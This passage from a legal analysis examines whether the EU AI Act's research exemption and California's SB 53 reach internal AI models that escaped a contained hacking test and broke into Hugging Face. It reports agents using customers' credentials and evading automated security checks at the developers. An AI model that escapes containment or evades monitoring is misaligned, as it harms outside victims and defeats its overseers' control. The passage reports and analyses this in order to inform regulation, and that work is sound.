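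The recital then makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the recital. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential to a product for third parties or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

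This argument works well for a model that a company's engineers use every day to write the code of its commercial chatbot, because the product depends on that use and the company could hardly call it a prototype. It is weaker for the model that broke into Hugging Face, because a few people were using that model in experiments. The recital is about the processes a company uses a model for. Hacking Hugging Face was not one of OpenAI's processes, so the break-in does not strengthen the argument, even though the agents used the login credentials of Hugging Face's customers and arguably affected people's rights.

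Geography is another obstacle, because putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if it happens in the EU, and OpenAI does most of its research in the United States. A company that kept an internal model away from its European offices would have a good argument that it had not put it into service in the EU.

A recital also has limited legal force, because the Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret the articles of a law, not to contradict them. The sentence about models with systemic risk may mean only that such models lose the exception for internal processes, and Recital 97 also states that the obligations apply once a model is on the market. The text therefore hardly supports a stronger conclusion than Andrš's, which is that such models "may" be covered.

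### Duties that reach back into development

Another argument starts from the models that OpenAI already sells. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess risks from the model's development as well as its release and use. The developer may also have to notify the Commission before training ends. According to the legal service Lexis+, the Commission accepts that some of a developer's duties concern development, despite the general exclusion of development.

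The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and count later versions by the same developer as the same model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, it might legally be a version of a model already on the market. The two were comparable in scale, but this doesn't show that they shared a run, since two separate runs can be equally large.

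The Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, is more explicit. Its signatories agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. A company that follows the Code would presumably have to consider whether it could lose control of its tests. But it has to send the AI Office a detailed report on a model only when it places that model on the market. Until then, the office has to rely mainly on the company's general safety framework, which describes its methods rather than each experiment. The Code explains duties set by the Act, so it cannot extend them to a model that the Act leaves out.

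The Commission has an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was on the EU market when the tests ran, switching off the filters around it probably did not make it a different model. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Whether an incident is reportable might depend on which models were in the test, though it should not. If the research model had acted alone, the damage to Hugging Face would have been much the same, but OpenAI would have had a far better argument that it had no obligations to the AI Office.

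OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had informed it before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Companies may be less willing to report an incident that no victim has noticed.

### When a test reaches the real world

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. Uuk told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent operating in the real world.

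His conclusion is attractive, but the Act's wording does not easily support it. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This implies that the company means to test outside, and OpenAI meant to keep its test inside. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers think the research exemption puts both companies' testing outside the Act's reach.

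Even if the Commission showed that Article 2(8) stops protecting a test once it reaches the real world, it would still have to find a duty that the company breached, and the duties on model developers depend on placing a model on the market.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law should be enough for frontier models but would need updating if the exemption was as broad as some lawyers think. He said the risk "materializes with technological availability" rather than with release.

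### The Commission's first enforcement steps

The Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before it gained its enforcement powers (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). At the end of August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. MLex reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the companies, and Virkkunen said it had left out some developers it was already in close dialogue with, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

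In early September Huxiu listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. According to Constantin, they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. That month Virkkunen publicly described questions about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. A company can be fined just for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the Commission can gather evidence before it settles how far the Act extends.

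On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's account of the report suggests that the Commission might get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That is probably its best route, since it relies on duties the companies already have for the models they sell. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

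The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, such as the two companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky answered that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with its own statement that research before release falls outside the Act, unless it distinguishes research from other internal use, which it has not yet done.

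As of early December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, found a breach or fined anyone over these incidents. It had also not said whether it considers OpenAI's research model to have been on the market. No court has ruled on what Recital 97 means for internal deployment, or on whether a test that escapes by accident is still exempt under Article 2(8).

Sources also disagree about what the Commission could do if it won. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot remove a model from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. He seems to be wrong about the law. Article 93 allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as The EU AI Act Newsletter explains. But that power would be useless against a model that was never on the market, so the Commission would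 have to rely on fines or on ordering better containment.

### What California asks about internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

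These duties would probably have applied to OpenAI's research model if it passed the compute threshold. They might have made the company think harder about the May and June warnings, though the act largely leaves the quality of the assessment to the developer. The summaries are also exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders cannot check them.

SB 53 is less helpful once something has gone wrong. Its definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both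 companies. A regulator could call that deception, but OpenAI could answer that evading a security check is not the same as deceiving the company, or that a hacking test is meant to provoke hacking.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Developer may have to notify the Commission; other duties disputed | Developer is covered above 10^26 operations |
| Staff use the model internally | Disputed | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk and send summaries to the state |
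| Model escapes from a test | Duty to report disputed if the model is unreleased | Developer must report only if the incident meets a narrow definition |
| Developer releases the model | All duties for that class of model apply | Developer must also publish information about the model |

California imposes lighter duties than the EU but is clearer about who must do what before a model is released. Huxiu notes that an Illinois measure also makes development a trigger for duties, but that in both states the main disclosure duties begin only at deployment. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would go further by having government evaluators test a model before its developer uses it internally.

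Hacking laws are a possible fallback. Huxiu observes that a person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of crimes. But those crimes generally require intent, and no one at OpenAI intended the attack. American states have started by gathering evidence. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later, in August, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena.

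### A question of when, not which

The EU could not have closed this gap by adding to its list of high-risk uses. Even if Annex III had included autonomous cyberattacks, a provider's duties would have begun only when it sold a system for that purpose or put one into service. But OpenAI was measuring hacking ability to decide what safeguards its products needed.

A lower compute threshold would not have helped either, because a model on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol is almost certainly far above 10^25 FLOP already. Even if the Commission cut the threshold to 10^20, OpenAI could make the same argument about the market. The same is true of a capability test, since nobody doubts that the research model was capable.

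Starting some of the duties earlier would help. Legislators could start them at the beginning of a large training run, at the first internal use, or at the first test in which a model shows a dangerous ability. The start of training is the easiest to identify but covers many models that turn out to be harmless. First internal use is closer to the danger, but a company would have to distinguish use from testing, and OpenAI's model was being tested when it escaped. A dangerous test result is a better-targeted trigger, but it comes too late if the test itself goes wrong.

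### Why exempt research at all

The exemption is deliberate, and for good reasons. Researchers make many models that are never released, and most are harmless or quickly abandoned, so writing customer documentation for each would waste time. The legislators also wanted to protect scientific freedom, which matters especially to universities and small laboratories that could not afford a compliance department.

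Testing also deserves some protection, because developers use it to find out what a model can do. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the usual filters because testing a heavily guarded model shows little about the model itself. If every dangerous result created new legal duties, companies might run fewer tests.

But the exemption is based on the assumption that research stays contained, which is reasonable for a model that can only answer questions but much less so for hundreds of agents with their own computers. An internal model can also be more dangerous than the version later released to customers, because its developer may not have finished its safety training or may have turned off its safeguards. The risk falls on outsiders who have no say in the experiment and, like Hugging Face, may not know it is happening.

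EU law already regulates some laboratory research even when the laboratory sells nothing. Directive 2009/41/EC requires laboratories to assess the risks of work with genetically modified microorganisms, contain them properly and notify the authorities. The rules are stricter for more dangerous organisms. Genetics research has continued under them, but an AI model is harder to classify in advance than a familiar microbe.

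A similar arrangement for AI could keep most of the exemption. Experimental models would still need no copyright policy, training summary or instructions for customers. Developers of models above the systemic-risk threshold would have to contain those models during tests and report any escape that affected someone else. Universities would rarely be covered, because few train models on that scale. Companies would have to report losing control of a test, but not discovering that a model was dangerous. A duty to report would change little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which told the Commission about their incidents voluntarily, but it would matter more for a company that preferred to keep quiet.
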